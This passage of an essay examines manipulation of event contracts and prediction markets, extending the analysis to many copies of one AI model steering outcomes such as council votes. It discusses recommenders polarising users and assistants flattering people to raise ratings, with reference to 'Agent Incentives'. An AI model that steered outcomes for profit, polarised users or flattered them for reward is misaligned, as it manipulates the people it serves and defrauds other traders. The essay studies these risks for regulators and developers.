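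Suppose 500 people each let a copy of one model trade for them, and each copy holds 300 contracts that pay out if a town council approves a stadium. If every copy emails the council in support, the chance of approval rises by 10 percentage points. That is worth $15,000 to the group. If each email contributes equally, one email raises the chance by 0.02 points, which is worth 6 cents to the customer whose agent sent it.

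Hardly anyone would write to the council for 6 cents. But an AI agent might be able to send an email for less than a cent, so writing could be profitable for each copy even if it counted only its own profit. If a developer trained the copies on the group's total profit, each email would be worth $30.

A limit of 300 contracts per person wouldn't prevent this, since every customer complies with it. The exchange would have to limit the combined holdings of accounts that use the same model. Knowing the customers' identities wouldn't be enough, because many unrelated people can use one model.

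Causal diagrams have the same problem. A diagram that draws each copy as a separate agent shows 500 small influences, while one that treats the choice of the model's general behaviour as a single decision shows one large influence. The second diagram is more useful to the developer, who can change all the copies at once by retraining the model.

The copies' combined influence depends on how similarly they behave. They may have different instructions or information, and copies that hold "No" contracts would have a reason to write against the stadium, so opposing emails might largely cancel out.

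### Safe outcomes can become steerable

An outcome that one agent can't affect may be easy for a more capable agent to change. A trader with a heater can barely move the average temperature across 20 weather stations, but someone who can break into the computer that calculates it could set it to any value. Adding more stations would protect against the heater but not the break-in.

A more capable agent can also make old methods take less time. The emails to the council would have worked just as well if people had written them, but writing them would have taken too long to be worthwhile.

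Exchanges assess their contracts before listing them, but a year-long contract could become much easier to manipulate after listing if a company releases a better AI model or the agents trading it gain access to new tools. An exchange that relied on its original assessment would miss the change.

For a developer, the change can happen within a single training run. Training an agent to get more clicks may also make it better at influencing people, so a measurement taken before training may be far too low by the end. The developer has to repeat the measurement during training and allow for untested methods of influence.

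### Where should the cut-off be?

Kalshi bans trading by people with even slight influence over the outcome, while determinative capacity requires complete control. Any threshold between these extremes needs a justification.

The profit condition supplies one. Manipulation is unprofitable as long as

Δp ≤ (C + F) / N

If acting costs $500, including the expected penalty, and traders can hold up to 25,000 contracts, an influence of two percentage points is tolerable. If the limit is 2,500 contracts, an influence of 20 points is tolerable. Setting the cut-off this way is better than choosing one percentage for every contract, because it takes the stakes into account. But the cost and the expected penalty are estimates, and doubling both doubles the cut-off. The exchange would also have to decide how much to allow for errors, or for people who manipulate an event for reasons other than money.

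A published cut-off helps exchanges plan, but it also encourages them to design contracts that fall just below it. PTG argued that a predictable framework lets trading firms commit money to these markets. The June proposal offered some predictability by describing which sports contracts would probably be acceptable. But it did not create a "safe harbor", a category that would pass automatically, and it said that no single factor would decide the result.

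### What if influence is the whole point?

A more basic objection is that people often pay for results because they want the recipient to influence those results. Salespeople earn commissions so that they will sell more, and executives receive shares so that they will try to make the company more valuable. Most useful AI agents also have to change something, whether by fixing a program or booking a flight. A rule against rewarding people or AI agents for outcomes they can influence would prohibit commissions, executive shares and rewards for completing such tasks. It would still allow a company to base its salespeople's pay on something they can't affect, such as the weather.

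Share ownership can even prevent harmful steering. In the launch example, an executive who owned 2% of the company would lose $40,000 from the delay, which would cancel the profit on the contracts. But the same shares could give the executive a reason to raise the share price by misleading investors.

One reply is to apply the test only to outcomes that are meant to convey information. An event contract is useful partly because its price is a forecast, whereas a sales commission isn't meant to forecast anything. In its June proposal, the CFTC makes the related argument that traders have little insight into single plays, so the prices of contracts on them contain little useful information.

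This reply works for many forecasting rewards and event contracts, but a rigged price can still be accurate, as it was when the politician bought contracts on "tariff" before saying the word. The politician still took money from other traders by changing the speech. Protecting the information in prices therefore can't be the only reason to prevent steering.

A company may also want both to forecast an outcome and to influence it. It might open an internal market on whether a product will launch on time to learn if the project is on schedule, while also wanting its engineers to meet the deadline. An engineer who holds "Yes" contracts has something like a bonus for meeting the deadline, while one who holds "No" contracts gains from missing it. The two may have equal influence over the launch date, but the company objects to the second arrangement.

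Another reply is to permit influence but block harmful ways of using it. In *Agent Incentives*, for example, the designers of a recommender want it to match posts to users' interests, but not to polarise users to make their clicks more predictable. To separate the two, the paper considers how likely a user would be to click on the usual posts if different posts had shaped their opinions.

A developer could study flattery in a similar way. Suppose users give a correct answer an average rating of 4.0, but give the same answer 4.6 when it follows a compliment. The compliment raises the average rating by 0.6 points, but this doesn't show that it is harmful. A tutor's encouragement might have the same effect on ratings and also help a student keep working.

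Both replies therefore bring back a value judgment, because somebody has to decide what an outcome is for or which ways of achieving it are acceptable. That judgment is narrower than deciding whether a whole contract or AI system is good for the public. People who disagree about flattery can still measure how much it raises ratings and use the same causal diagram to discuss what to change.

*Agent Incentives* gives another example, in which a university predicts applicants' grades partly from the high school they attended. In the example, race affects which school a student attends, so the predictions can depend on race even though the university doesn't use race as an input. Removing the school from the data would prevent this but would also remove useful information about the student's education. The diagram shows how race can affect the predictions, but the university has to decide whether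 that effect is acceptable.

Influence also doesn't explain every objection to a contract. The June proposal treats a contract on crime rates across a wide area much more favourably than one on a specific crime. Influence explains a lot of this difference, since a trader could commit the specific crime but could hardly change the rate. But the proposal also objects to letting people "profit from the potential assassination of a human being", and that objection applies even to a trader who has no way to affect the outcome.
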